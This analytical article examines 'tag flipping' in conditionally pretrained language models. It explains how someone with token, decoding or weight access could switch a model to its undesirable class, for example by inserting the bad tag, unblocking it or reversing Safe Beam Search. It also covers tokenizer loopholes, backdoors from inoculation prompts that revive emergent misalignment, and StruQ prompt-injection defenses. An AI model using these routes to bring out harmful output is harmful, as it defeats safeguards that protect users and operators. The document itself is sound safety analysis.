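# Tag flipping and the dual-use risk of conditionally pretrained language models

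## What are conditional pretraining and tag flipping?

Conditional pretraining trains a language model on labeled text from the start, so that whoever runs the finished model can steer its output by choosing a label. For instance, a developer might label sentences as civil or abusive, train on both kinds, and then request only civil text. The abusive sentences stay in the data because a model can learn grammar, facts and much else from them, and the developer relies on the label to keep abuse out of the output. Tag flipping uses the same control to produce the unwanted text, either by making the model generate under that text's label or by reversing a rule that steers the model away from it. The labels therefore pose a dual-use risk, since anyone who controls them could request only the harmful text.

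The developer labels training text with a good tag if they want the model to produce text like it, and with a bad tag if they don't. Text with the bad tag forms the undesirable class, and the developer decides what goes into it. In the early experiments, this class contained insults, personal data and untidy computer code. Flipping the tag to get untidy code is not very dangerous, but the danger is greater if a developer uses the same method on passages about weapons or fraud.

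### Tokens, weights and decoding

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary, and a program called the tokenizer converts text into these numbers and back. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine these probabilities. Pretraining starts with random weights and runs through a very large body of text, adjusting the weights to make each token that actually came next more probable.

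Decoding turns the model's probabilities into text. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, forbid a token by setting its probability to zero, or extend several drafts in parallel and keep the most likely one. These choices aren't part of the model's weights, so two people can run the same model under different rules.

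Some vocabulary entries, such as the end-of-document marker, don't stand for ordinary text. The tags in the two designs below are entries of this kind. A developer can also make a tag a reserved token, which the software should never produce from text a user types. Typing the tag's name then produces only the ordinary tokens that spell it.

### A tag before every sentence

Researchers had long put control tokens at the start of a document to mark some property of it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead put a token before each sentence (or each line, for code) and found that this worked substantially better. Their experiment on toxic language illustrates the procedure.

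1. Software splits 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of text, into sentences.
2. Detoxify, a classifier of toxic comments, estimates the probability that each sentence is toxic. The sentence's reward $R$ is that probability with a minus sign, so cleaner sentences score higher.
3. A sentence whose reward reaches a threshold $t$ gets the good tag in front of it. Every other sentence gets the bad tag.
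4. A small model with 124 million weights trains from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens of this material, tags and text together.
5. To generate, the software supplies the good tag and lets the model continue from there.

The threshold determines which sentences get the bad tag, and Korbak and colleagues set it strictly. For personal data and code style, they set it at zero. The reward there is minus the number of detected problems per character, so a single detection gives a sentence the bad tag. For toxicity, they list a threshold of $5.6 \cdot 10^{-4}$. The reward is never positive, so this figure only makes sense as a probability of toxicity. On that reading, a sentence gets the good tag only if the classifier puts its chance of being toxic at or below about 0.06%. Many inoffensive sentences must fail this test, so the bad tag in this experiment is closer to "not clearly harmless" than to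 "abusive", which limits how reliably flipping the tag could produce toxic text.

The training objective is a small change to the ordinary one. Take a document $x$ that consists of the sentences $x^1, \dots, x^n$, and write $\pi_\theta$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns. Ordinary pretraining maximises the log-probability of the text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

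Here $x^{<i}$ stands for all the sentences before the $i$-th. Conditional training puts a tag $c^i$ before each sentence and maximises the log-probability of the whole tagged sequence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

The chain rule of probability splits this into two kinds of term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \log \pi_\theta(c^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i}) + \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid c^{\le i}, x^{<i}) \Big]$$

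The model learns to predict the next tag from the text so far, and then to predict the sentence that belongs to that tag. The objective gives good and bad sentences equal weight. It does not penalize abusive text under the bad tag, and it rises as the model gets better at producing such text there. Two of the rival methods in the same paper work differently. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in low-scoring sentences, and filtering drops low-scoring documents from the data.

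A simplified equation for a single sentence $s$ shows what this does to the model:

$$\pi(s) = \pi(\text{good})\,\pi(s \mid \text{good}) + \pi(\text{bad})\,\pi(s \mid \text{bad})$$

An ordinary model learns the blend on the left, while a conditionally pretrained model learns the separate ingredients on the right, and the good tag selects one of them. The other ingredient is stored in the same weights, undiluted by good text. This describes an ideal model that fits its data perfectly, and how closely a real model matches it has to be measured. With the good tag, Korbak and colleagues measured an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary training. They also cite the technical report on Google's PaLM 2 model as follow-up work that got good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data.

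Two implementation details matter for tag flipping. Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the model's general ability and meant it had some training on untagged text. When they sampled text for the toxicity and personal-data experiments, they started with the good tag and then set the probability of both tags to zero. Without this step, a model that had learned to predict tags would generate them between sentences, and after a hostile passage the most likely next tag may well be the bad one.

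A flip in this design changes a single token, replacing the good tag with the bad one. The weights, the prompt and the rest of the software stay the same. A flip can also happen less deliberately if the block on the bad tag fails or someone removes it, because the model can then generate that tag midway through a text and continue under it.

### A warning token inside unsafe text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, with 1.7 billion weights, using a different kind of tag. They left safe text untagged and inserted a warning token at random positions in unsafe text, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, so a passage of 1,000 tokens would contain about fifty warnings. To find unsafe passages, they scored text from 0 (safe) to 5 with two classifiers and used the higher score, because they preferred false alarms to misses. Of the three warning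 rates they tried (3%, 5% and 10%), 5% gave the lowest attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils.

Besides adding the tag, Maini and colleagues rewrote risky web pages as educational text, turned the worst material into dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and added moral lessons. Without the tag, these changes lowered the attack success rate from 38.8% to 20.0% on a model that was later trained further on harmless mathematics problems. Adding the tag lowered the rate to about 8%.

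Because the warnings sit inside the unsafe text, each tends to follow the other in the training data. A high probability of a warning is therefore a sign that the preceding text may be unsafe. Maini and colleagues use this sign in Safe Beam Search, a variant of beam search, the standard decoding procedure that extends several drafts (the beams) in parallel and keeps the most likely ones. At each step, Safe Beam Search does the following.

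- It extends every draft by each of its likeliest next tokens, which gives a pool of candidates.
- For each candidate it runs the model one token further and notes the probability that the warning token would come next.
- It throws away the half of the pool in which that probability is highest.
- From the rest it keeps the $k$ candidates with the highest overall likelihood, where $k$ is the chosen number of drafts.

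Suppose that four candidates, A, B, C and D, are listed from most to least likely, and that the warning token would follow them with probabilities of 4%, 0.1%, 3% and 0.2%. Ordinary beam search with two drafts keeps A and B. Safe Beam Search first drops A and C, the candidates most likely to be followed by the warning token, and keeps B and D.

Why should such small probabilities carry information? If warnings fill about one position in twenty of unsafe text and none of safe text, a model that fits its training data well will give the warning a probability of roughly

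$$\pi_\theta(\text{warning} \mid y) \approx 0.05 \cdot P(\text{unsafe} \mid y)$$

after a draft $y$. A warning probability of 4% would then correspond to a chance of about 80% that the passage is of the unsafe kind. The approximation has a weak spot. Unsafe training text carries a warning every twenty tokens or so, whereas a draft under construction normally carries none, and a long stretch without warnings looks like safe text whatever it contains. How far this dulls the alarm in practice is an empirical matter.

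The rule is also relative. It discards half of the candidates at every step, however harmful or harmless they are, and never compares the alarm with a fixed limit, so a harmful continuation survives when every likely one is harmful.

A flip can take two forms here, neither of which requires changing the weights. Somebody can place the warning token in the model's input, so that the context resembles the flagged passages in the training data. This relies on the tendency of unsafe text to follow the warning. Safe Beam Search never uses that association, so a good alarm doesn't prove that the association is strong. Somebody can also reverse the search rule, so that it discards the half of the pool with the weakest alarm. In the invented example, the reversed rule keeps A and C. The reversed search relies on the alarm itself, so the design suggests that an alarm that protects better should also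 be a better guide to harmful text.

### Four levels of access

Who can carry out a flip depends on how much of the system a person controls.

Someone using a chat window can supply only **typed text**, while the operator's software adds the good tag and runs the tokenizer. If the tag is a reserved token and the software works correctly, this user cannot flip it, but can still try to provoke harmful output with a cleverly worded prompt. Korbak and colleagues simulated this case by having another language model write hostile prompts over ten rounds, while the target model always ran under the good tag with the bad tag blocked. The responses got worse from round to round with no clear plateau, but on toxicity and personal data they stayed far better than those of an ordinary model. Harmful output of this kind comes from a failure of the good tag rather than from a flip, and a remedy for one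 won't necessarily help with the other.

**Token access** is the ability to choose the token numbers that go into the model. Someone with token access can insert the bad tag or the warning token directly, even though the tokenizer won't produce it from typed text. This is enough for a flip in the sentence-level design, and for the input form of a flip in the other design.

The **decoding settings** determine how the software turns probabilities into text. A person with enough control over them can unblock the bad tag, or turn off or reverse Safe Beam Search. An interface that only lets the caller adjust randomness gives no control over the tag, but one that lets the caller alter the probability of individual tokens might. Someone may have control over the decoding settings or token access without having both, so neither ranks above the other.

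**Weight access** means having the model's parameters, and it includes everything described above. The holder can run the model on their own machines, with their own tokenizer and search rule, and can train it further. An operator who discovers misuse can close an interface or change its settings, but cannot recall weights that others have copied.

The developer has all four from the start, so a flip doesn't require an outside attacker. A careless change to the software that supplies the tag, or an employee with a motive, would be enough.

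### Where the worry began

The worry appears to go back to the first public discussion of the method, under the post *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, which presented the paper on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI safety. One commenter asked whether anybody had tested the model in its bad mode. The commenter reasoned that the two tokens were meant to make good and bad capabilities easy to call up, and that nobody would want the "good/evil switch" to end up on the wrong side. The thread also covered sabotaging the bad sentences in the training data, with a guess that this would harm the model's abilities under the good tag too. The guess is reasonable because both tags draw on the same weights, but the comment didn't include a test of it.

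On 28 November 2023, Dearnaley (2023) responded to the paper on the AI Alignment Forum in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*. He thought the method promising enough to lower his P(doom), slang for one's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, and he wanted to extend it to tags for conduct such as deceit and crime. A commenter liked the idea but objected that a software bug or leaked weights could turn it into a recipe for a maximally misaligned system. A reply conceded that publishing the weights of a model with a criminality tag trained into it "would seem unwise", but added that permanently switching off such a tag would make the model bad at writing crime fiction.

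## What comes out when the undesirable tag is switched on?

A member of the research team answered the commenter's question about the bad mode in the same forum thread, saying that they had tried it and that the models tended to produce toxic text. The reply added that only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good tag and the other 95% got the bad one, so text under the bad tag wasn't always bad. The reply gave no scores, but that split and the other modes' scores allow a rough estimate. The same calculation helps predict how much a flip should matter in different cases.

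### How far a tag can shift the output

Write $p(x)$ for the probability that a model generates a text $x$ with no tag, and $p(x \mid \text{bad})$ for the probability under the bad tag. The lift is the second divided by the first, so a lift of 20 means that the bad tag makes the text twenty times likelier. Bayes' rule connects the probability of a text given a tag with the probability of a tag given the text:

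$$p(x \mid \text{bad}) = \frac{p(\text{bad} \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(\text{bad})}$$

Dividing both sides by $p(x)$ gives the lift:

$$\text{lift}(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{bad})}{p(x)} = \frac{p(\text{bad} \mid x)}{p(\text{bad})} \le \frac{1}{p(\text{bad})}$$

Here $p(\text{bad})$ is the share of the training text that carries the bad tag, and $p(\text{bad} \mid x)$ is the chance that the labeling software would tag $x$ as bad. The upper bound on the right follows because that chance can't exceed 1. The formula assumes the model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. A conditionally pretrained model is trained on little untagged text, so in practice the best estimate of $p(x)$ comes from an ordinary model trained on the same material.

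| Share of training text with the bad tag | Highest possible lift |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 5% | 20 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 95% | 1.05 |

A rare tag can therefore change a model's output a lot if it marks the right text, while a tag on nearly everything can't change it much. Suppose that harmful passages make up 1% of the data, and that a tag covering 1.2% of the data catches 90% of them. Three quarters of the tagged text is then harmful, and so is about three quarters of what a calibrated model writes under the tag. If a more cautious developer tags half of the data and catches every harmful passage, the tag has a weaker effect, and only 2% of the output under it is harmful.

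The lift is the same for any two passages that the labeling software would certainly tag, however bad each one is, so their relative frequency doesn't change. If the class contains a thousand crude insults for every detailed threat, the model produces roughly that mixture under the bad tag. A tag on 5% of the data raises the chance of a particular text from one in a million to at most twenty in a million. The output therefore depends a good deal on what else the developer put in the same class.

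Most people use a model with a prompt, and the formula changes only slightly when a prompt $q$ comes first:

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{bad}, q)}{p(x \mid q)} = \frac{p(\text{bad} \mid x, q)}{p(\text{bad} \mid q)} \le \frac{1}{p(\text{bad} \mid q)}$$

How much the tag can raise the probability of a continuation depends on how often bad text follows the prompt. If bad text follows nine times in ten, as it might after the opening lines of an abusive rant, the tag can make any continuation at most 1.11 times as likely. If it follows once in 10,000 times, as it might after a question about baking, the limit is 10,000 times as likely. The tag can therefore have the largest effect when nothing in the prompt hints at harm.

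Korbak and colleagues searched for hostile prompts, and their results give an idea of the first situation. The most effective prompts they list against the ordinary model are short strings of abuse. The responses had an average toxicity score of 0.96 out of a maximum of 1, so no tag could add more than 0.04. Against the conditionally trained model under its good tag, the most effective prompts listed reached only 0.16. The search found different prompts for each model, so the two figures don't compare responses to the same prompts. They still suggest that after a hostile prompt, switching to the bad tag would produce little that an ordinary model wouldn't, while removing most of the protection the good tag had given.

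It therefore matters what the bad mode is compared with. The ratio of the bad mode to the good mode is

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{bad})}{p(x \mid \text{good})} = \frac{p(\text{bad} \mid x)}{p(\text{good} \mid x)} \cdot \frac{p(\text{good})}{p(\text{bad})}$$

and it has no ceiling, because $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ can be as close to zero as one likes. A report that a flip made the output a hundred times more toxic could mean that the bad mode is terrible or merely that the good mode is very clean. The operator of a chatbot should care about this ratio, since it measures how much protection a flip removes. For someone who could simply use an ordinary model instead, the lift is the relevant number.

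All of this describes a model straight from pretraining. If a developer then trains it to refuse harmful requests, its untagged behavior no longer matches the frequencies in the pretraining data, so the formula's ceiling no longer holds. If the bad tag bypasses the refusals, it could add far more than that ceiling.

### The toxicity experiment worked through

The same reasoning works for averages. Let $b$ be the share of text with the bad tag. If an ordinary model blends the two modes in the proportions of the training data, its average toxicity score is

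$$T_{\text{ordinary}} = (1-b)\,T_{\text{good}} + b\,T_{\text{bad}}$$

and therefore

$$T_{\text{bad}} = \frac{T_{\text{ordinary}} - (1-b)\,T_{\text{good}}}{b}$$

With the averages given earlier (0.0141 for the ordinary model, 0.0011 under the good tag) and the bad tag on 95% of the sentences, the bad mode comes out at

$$T_{\text{bad}} = \frac{0.0141 - 0.05 \cdot 0.0011}{0.95} \approx 0.0148$$

That is about 5% above the ordinary model, although it is more than thirteen times the score of the good mode. If the bad tag had marked only the worst 5% of sentences and the good mode had kept its score, the result would have been

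$$T_{\text{bad}} = \frac{0.0141 - 0.95 \cdot 0.0011}{0.05} \approx 0.26$$

If the scores were read as probabilities, 0.26 would mean that about one sample in four is toxic, and 0.0148 would mean about one in 68. The two cases use the same data and training method and differ only in where the line between good and bad is drawn.

The paper doesn't give the share of sentences that got each tag, so values other than the 5/95 split are worth trying to see how much these figures depend on the inputs.

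| Share with the bad tag | Score under the good tag | Estimated score under the bad tag | Compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0011 | 0.0148 | 1.05 times |
| 80% | 0.0011 | 0.0174 | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 0.0011 | 0.027 | 1.9 times |
| 5% | 0.0011 | 0.26 | 18.5 times |
| 5% | 0.0050 | 0.19 | 13 times |

The conclusion about the actual experiment is fairly safe, because even if the bad tag had covered only half of the sentences, the bad mode would be less than twice as toxic as an ordinary model. The rare-tag figure is less certain. A good tag that covers 95% of the text includes many mildly rude sentences, so the good mode's toxicity would probably be higher than 0.0011. The last row of the table accounts for this.

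The calculation also assumes that the model is calibrated and that scores for generated samples average in the same way as scores for sentences. There is some evidence that these assumptions don't both hold exactly. If the threshold is read as described earlier, no training sentence with the good tag scored above 0.00056, so the average for these sentences can't be higher than that. Yet the samples generated under the good tag averaged 0.0011, about twice as much. One possible reason is that the model doesn't fully separate the two modes. If roughly 4% of the good mode's output came from the bad mode's distribution, that would be enough to explain the gap. Another possible reason is that Korbak and colleagues scored their training text sentence by sentence but scored each generated sample, up to 128 tokens long, as a whole. The classifier may not score a paragraph as the average of its sentences.

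The sampling settings could also distort the estimate. Korbak and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which favors likely tokens, and cut off the least likely tokens, which together held about a tenth of the probability at each step. Both settings tend to suppress rare tokens. Toxic words are rare for an ordinary model but would be much less rare under a narrow bad tag, so the true score under such a tag could be higher than 0.26.

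An estimated average toxicity score of 0.0148 hardly supports the remark that the models "tended" to produce toxic text under the bad tag. The remark may have meant only that this text was more toxic than the very clean text produced under the good tag, or the true score may have been higher than the estimate. A published score for the bad tag would settle this.

Switching on the undesirable tag would probably have only a weak effect in the personal-data experiment as well. The detector flagged email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, but also the names of people, places and organizations, so any sentence that mentions Paris or the United Nations would get that tag if the detector worked properly. Under the tag, the model would probably write ordinary prose with many proper names and only occasionally someone's phone number.

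### What researchers have measured

Several teams trained models with toxic and non-toxic labels but tested only the non-toxic label. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes an early case, in which researchers trained GPT-2 further on documents marked with a toxic or non-toxic token, then put the non-toxic token before their prompts when generating text.

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) used labels from the start of training. Their labels come close to the rare, pure tag described above. They split the training data into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. Only 4.14% of the samples scored 0.5 or higher. They gave a toxic label to nine in ten of these, or 3.73% of the data. In one version, the label was an ordinary English sentence introducing a toxic post.

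The formula gives a toxic sample in this design a lift of $0.9 / 0.0373$, or about 24, compared with 1.05 in the other experiment. Whether the model would have reached that lift is unknown, because Prabhumoye and colleagues didn't measure how much toxic text the toxic label produces. They do acknowledge in their limitations section that the label would make the model generate such text. This is believable, because their results for the non-toxic label show that a model of this kind responds to labels. Putting the non-toxic sentence in front reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts by about 61% compared with an ordinary model.

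One of their side experiments suggests a limit to the advantage of rare tags. They replaced the two coarse labels with each sample's toxicity score, written in front of it to two decimal places. Conditioning on a low score reduced the chance of toxic output by only 7%, compared with 36% for the coarse labels. A plausible reason is that exact scores spread the data over many labels, leaving fewer examples of each. The ceiling of $1/p(\text{bad})$ rises as a tag gets rarer, but a model also needs enough examples to learn what the tag means.

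In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) measured the output under undesirable labels, but in a model that had already finished pretraining. Their method repeats three steps.

1. The model writes continuations of a set of prompts, and a classifier scores them for toxicity.
2. The software sorts all the continuations collected so far into five equal groups, from most to least toxic, and gives each group its own token.
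3. The model trains on continuations from every group, with the group's token in front.

At every stage of training examined, toxicity fell steadily from the token for the worst group to the token for the best, so the undesirable labels did lead the model to produce worse text. This is the clearest measurement of the effect in a model trained on such tokens, and it agrees with the forum remark about the bad mode.

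The size of the effect doesn't carry over to conditional pretraining, however. Each token covered a fifth of the collected text, so the lift relative to that collection was at most 5. Lu and colleagues also penalized the model under every token, including the worst, for drifting away from its original behavior. The meaning of the tokens changed during training too. New continuations came only from the token for the best group, so the collection became cleaner and its worst fifth became milder. Toxicity fell even under the worst token. In conditional pretraining the bad text is fixed in advance, so it doesn't become milder during training.

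### Traits that return with their prompt

More recent evidence comes from inoculation prompting, a method for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. The examples contain both a trait the developer wants and one the developer doesn't. During training, the prompt includes an instruction to show the unwanted trait. When the model is in use, the operator leaves the instruction out, and the trait appears much less often. The instruction works rather like a bad tag written in ordinary words.

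In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an instruction used in training is given again afterwards. They trained models on insecure code, with a prompt that described the assistant as malicious and evil. Training on such code can make a model behave maliciously in conversations unrelated to code, a side effect called emergent misalignment. After training, the models behaved well with no special prompt and with a standard prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. But the malicious behavior was relatively easy to elicit with a prompt that described the assistant as evil.

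A model may act evil simply because it was told to, whatever its training, and this could account for part of the result. It's a poorer explanation for the effects of two other prompts in the same test. One stated that the model writes insecure code and the other that it writes secure code, and both brought out some malicious behavior in unrelated conversations. Neither prompt is an instruction to be malicious, and the second calls for the opposite of the bad code in the training data. The trait seems to have become attached to the general setting as well as to the instruction.

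Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, found the same problem in further experiments. Prompts that negated the training instruction, copied its structure or shared its keywords could all bring back the unwanted trait. They call these surprising backdoors because nobody planted them on purpose. They compared the method with one that replaces the instruction with a small add-on to the model's weights. The add-on supplies the unwanted trait during training, and the developer discards it before use. The basic version of the add-on method left fewer and much weaker backdoors, so at least part of the problem comes from using a prompt to supply the trait.

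When a label is written in ordinary language, someone may be able to call up the undesirable class with a phrase that resembles the label, without learning the label itself. A token that stands for no ordinary words has no phrases close to it in spelling or meaning, so these results probably overstate the problem for designs that use one.

The comparison with conditional pretraining has another weakness. In the usual form of inoculation prompting, every fine-tuning example carries the instruction, so $p(\text{bad})$ is 1 within that data and the lift formula predicts no effect. The contrast has to come from how the model behaved without the instruction before fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a mathematical account of this. Suppose the training examples reward sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, at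 a level of 90 on some scale. A model that starts at 20 has to move 70 points, and some of that change will carry over to other situations. If the instruction alone already raises the model to 85, training only has to add 5 points, so little can carry over.

Their experiments fit this account. The more an instruction brought out the trait before training, the less of the trait remained after training once the instruction was removed. Conditional pretraining can't work this way, because a new control token has no meaning at the start of pretraining and so can't bring out any trait. The model has to learn what the tag means from the differences between the tagged texts, and the shares in the lift formula do matter for that.

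### Willingness and competence

Nearly all of these measurements concern willingness, by which I mean nothing more than how often a model produces text of the harmful kind.

Competence, meaning whether the text would work if somebody relied on it, is a separate matter. The distinction matters a great deal for instructions, since a confidently worded but wrong recipe for a weapon is of little use to an attacker, but hardly at all for insults, which need no expertise. Personal data falls in between. The detector in the experiment above counted strings that look like phone numbers without checking whether they belonged to anyone, so a flip could raise the score with invented numbers.

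A chance of producing harmful text that works is the product of both factors:

$$P(\text{working harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \cdot P(\text{correct} \mid \text{attempt})$$

The lift formula mostly concerns the first factor. The second could decrease when the bad tag is on, because the model imitates the tagged class, including its mistakes. If the dangerous passages in the training data come mainly from boastful amateurs, the model's output under that tag should sound like theirs.

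In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model performs under a disreputable label, which few studies have done. They put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training and left the domains out for the last 10%. They then tested a model with 1.6 billion weights on four sets of multiple-choice questions, putting different domains before the questions. These included boards.4chan.org, a forum known for offensive content, and factmonster.com, a trivia site.

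| Test | No domain | boards.4chan.org | factmonster.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 69.6% | 66.7% | 70.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 43.2% | 41.1% | 45.7% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 54.7% | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 48.4% | 47.8% | 52.4% |

The model was nearly as competent with the forum's domain as with no label. All four scores fell, but only by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. With 1,000 questions per test, a single score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller losses could be noise. Gao and colleagues didn't measure how toxic the output was with the forum's domain. They tested toxicity only with Wikipedia's domain, which made the output less toxic.

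They also found that invented domains could improve scores if the name suggested a suitable source, such as a quiz site. An invented disreputable name might work the same way, but they didn't test one. It's unclear whether the forum's domain lowered the scores because the model had less knowledge available or because it was imitating people who get things wrong, in which case the knowledge would still be in the weights.

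The two modes of a conditionally pretrained model probably share most of their knowledge, since they share all of their weights. When Korbak and colleagues trained their toxicity models further on eight language-understanding tasks, the conditionally pretrained model averaged 71.4 and the ordinary model 72.1, so the tagged data had evidently built much the same general ability. But they tested code-writing only under the good tag, and according to the forum reply, the team hadn't systematically compared abilities in the two modes.

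An experiment by Riché and colleagues suggests that labels may separate skills less well than tendencies. They trained a model on French text in a letter-shifting cipher that it couldn't write when asked. They wanted it to learn French but not the cipher. The model learned the cipher despite an inoculation prompt meant to contain it. Without any containment, the quality of the decoded French was near zero after 5,000 examples, about 0.05 after 15,000 and above 0.20 after 50,000.

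If pretraining works similarly, a model needs a fair amount of text to learn a skill that appears only in the undesirable class, and tagging that text as bad may not stop the model from using the skill in the good mode. A very rare class could therefore be easy to elicit but contain too little text to teach anything difficult. Rarity would offer little protection where the good text teaches the same skill, as a chemistry textbook does.

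Competence would have to collapse under the bad tag to cancel out a large rise in harmful attempts. Suppose that a flip raises the rate of attempts from 3% to 60%, and that correctness drops in the same proportion as the ARC-Challenge score, by about 5%. Working harmful answers then become nineteen times as common. Lost accuracy matters more in long procedures than in multiple-choice questions, because every step has to be right. If a procedure has twenty independent steps and accuracy falls from 98% to 95% per step, the chance of getting all of them right falls from about 67% to 36%. Even this would only roughly halve the effect of the flip. The losses that Gao and colleagues measured were small and don't suggest a collapse, at least on school-level questions.

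## Can reserved tokens stop users from switching the tag?

A user in a chat window could flip the tag only by typing the bad tag into the model's input, and whether that works depends on how the tokenizer handles typed text. It doesn't work if the tag is reserved and the software is configured correctly. But the user can still influence which class of text the model writes, because the model's output depends on the surrounding words as well as the tag.

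### From typed characters to tokens

Suppose the bad tag is number 50,258 in the vocabulary and is written `<bad>`. A user types those five characters. Tokenizer software commonly has a setting that controls how they are handled. If recognition of reserved tokens is on, the tokenizer first searches the text for their written names and converts each one into a single number, then splits the rest into ordinary pieces. If recognition is off, it handles the five characters like any other text. With invented numbers, the results look like this:

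| Recognition of reserved tokens | Numbers the model receives | What they stand for |
|---|---|---|
| On | 50258 | The bad tag |
| Off | 27, 8120, 29 | An opening bracket, the word "bad", a closing bracket |

The model receives only the numbers, so nothing in its input shows that the characters were the same in both cases. In pretraining, number 50,258 came before bad sentences. The three ordinary tokens appeared wherever brackets and that word occurred, for instance in web page code. They therefore carry the everyday meaning of the word but not the association the developer trained into the tag.

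Operators have a practical reason to leave recognition on, because their own software has to insert the good tag. The easiest way is to put the tag's name and the user's message into one string and tokenize it, but the tokenizer then also converts any tag the user typed. A safer program tokenizes the message separately with recognition off, then puts the good tag's number in front. It could instead delete the names of reserved tokens from the message, but this only works if the list of names is complete and the deletion catches every occurrence.

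None of this restrains someone with token access, who can send 50,258 directly.

### Reserved delimiters in StruQ

Security researchers have tested a similar defense against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model should only process, such as a web page or an email. AIhub's *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (2025) traces the problem to inputs in which nothing separates the operator's prompt from the data, and to training that teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

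*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2025) reserves certain tokens as delimiters between prompt and data and removes them from the data, so only the system's designer can place one. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on a mixture of clean examples and examples with an extra instruction planted in the data, to teach it to follow only the instruction in the prompt. Injections written without an optimization program succeeded less than 2% of the time. Injections that a program had optimized against the model also succeeded much less often than before, but the 2% figure doesn't cover them.

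An operator could use the same filter for a conditionally pretrained model, with the good and bad tags in place of the delimiters. The fine-tuning is harder to copy, because StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in the data, while a chatbot has to respond to what its user writes. The 2% figure measures how often the model followed planted instructions, so it isn't an estimate of how often a tag flip would succeed. Research on deployed services has found that stripping reserved tokens from user input is not sufficient protection.

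### Tags that anyone can type

Some labels, such as the web domains that Gao and colleagues put before their training documents, are ordinary text, so there is no reserved token to protect. A user can type any domain, including one that doesn't exist. An operator could delete web addresses from messages, but then the chatbot couldn't answer questions about websites.

In a side experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string of letters and digits and retrained the model. Its average score over ten tests was 56.7%, the same as with readable domains, so the model seems to benefit from knowing which documents belong together rather than from the meaning of the names. As a partial remedy, a developer could therefore use secret random strings as labels, and a user would have to guess or steal one to switch the tag. The developer would have to keep the list secret for as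 long as the model was in use. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether such strings steer the tone of the output as well as readable domains do.

It's less clear whether users can type the warning token from *Safety Pretraining*. Maini and colleagues call it a special token. An overlapping team reused the method in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). In one paragraph, they call the tag a special token but also say they implemented it as ordinary text. If the tokenizer splits the tag into ordinary pieces, anybody can type it.

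Two points suggest that the tag is a single token. The remark about ordinary text explains why the training objective needed no change, so it may only mean that the model predicts the tag like any other token. Safe Beam Search also checks only the next token for the warning. If the warning were split into several tokens, the search would measure only the probability of the first, perhaps an opening bracket, which is common in harmless code. Anyone with the released tokenizer could check whether the tag has its own entry. Even if it does, an operator still needs to make sure that a tag typed by a user isn't encoded as the reserved token.

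### The model infers the class from context

Even with a perfect filter, the user's words remain in the input, and they are evidence about what kind of text this is. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a training set drawn from two sources, Wikipedia and the discussion site Reddit. Write $w$ for the next token and $h$ for the text so far. A model without labels has to blend its predictions for the two sources:

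$$p(w \mid h) = p(\text{Wikipedia} \mid h)\,p(w \mid \text{Wikipedia}, h) + p(\text{Reddit} \mid h)\,p(w \mid \text{Reddit}, h)$$

The first factor in each product is the probability of that source given the text so far, so whoever writes the text can change that probability. A few Reddit-style sentences may be enough to make the model continue in that style.

The same reasoning applies to good and bad text. Suppose that 1% of the training text is bad and that each sentence a user writes is five times as likely to occur in bad text as in good text. If the sentences count as independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives the odds after $n$ sentences:

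$$\frac{p(\text{bad} \mid n)}{p(\text{good} \mid n)} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \cdot 5^{\,n}$$

The probability of the bad class rises from 1% to about 5% after one sentence, 20% after two, 56% after three and 86% after four. At 86%, the ceiling derived earlier implies that adding the bad tag could make a continuation at most 1.16 times as likely as without it. A real model would probably shift more slowly, because sentences on one topic provide overlapping evidence. But a user who can write at length can still get most of the tag's effect from an untagged model.

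If the operator's software supplies the good tag, an ideal model does not have to infer the class and predicts $p(w \mid \text{good}, h)$ whatever the user has written. Real models fall short of this, as they did on the hostile prompts in the toxicity experiment. The warning-token design is more exposed because it leaves safe text untagged, so the context alone determines the class unless Safe Beam Search or later training counteracts its influence.

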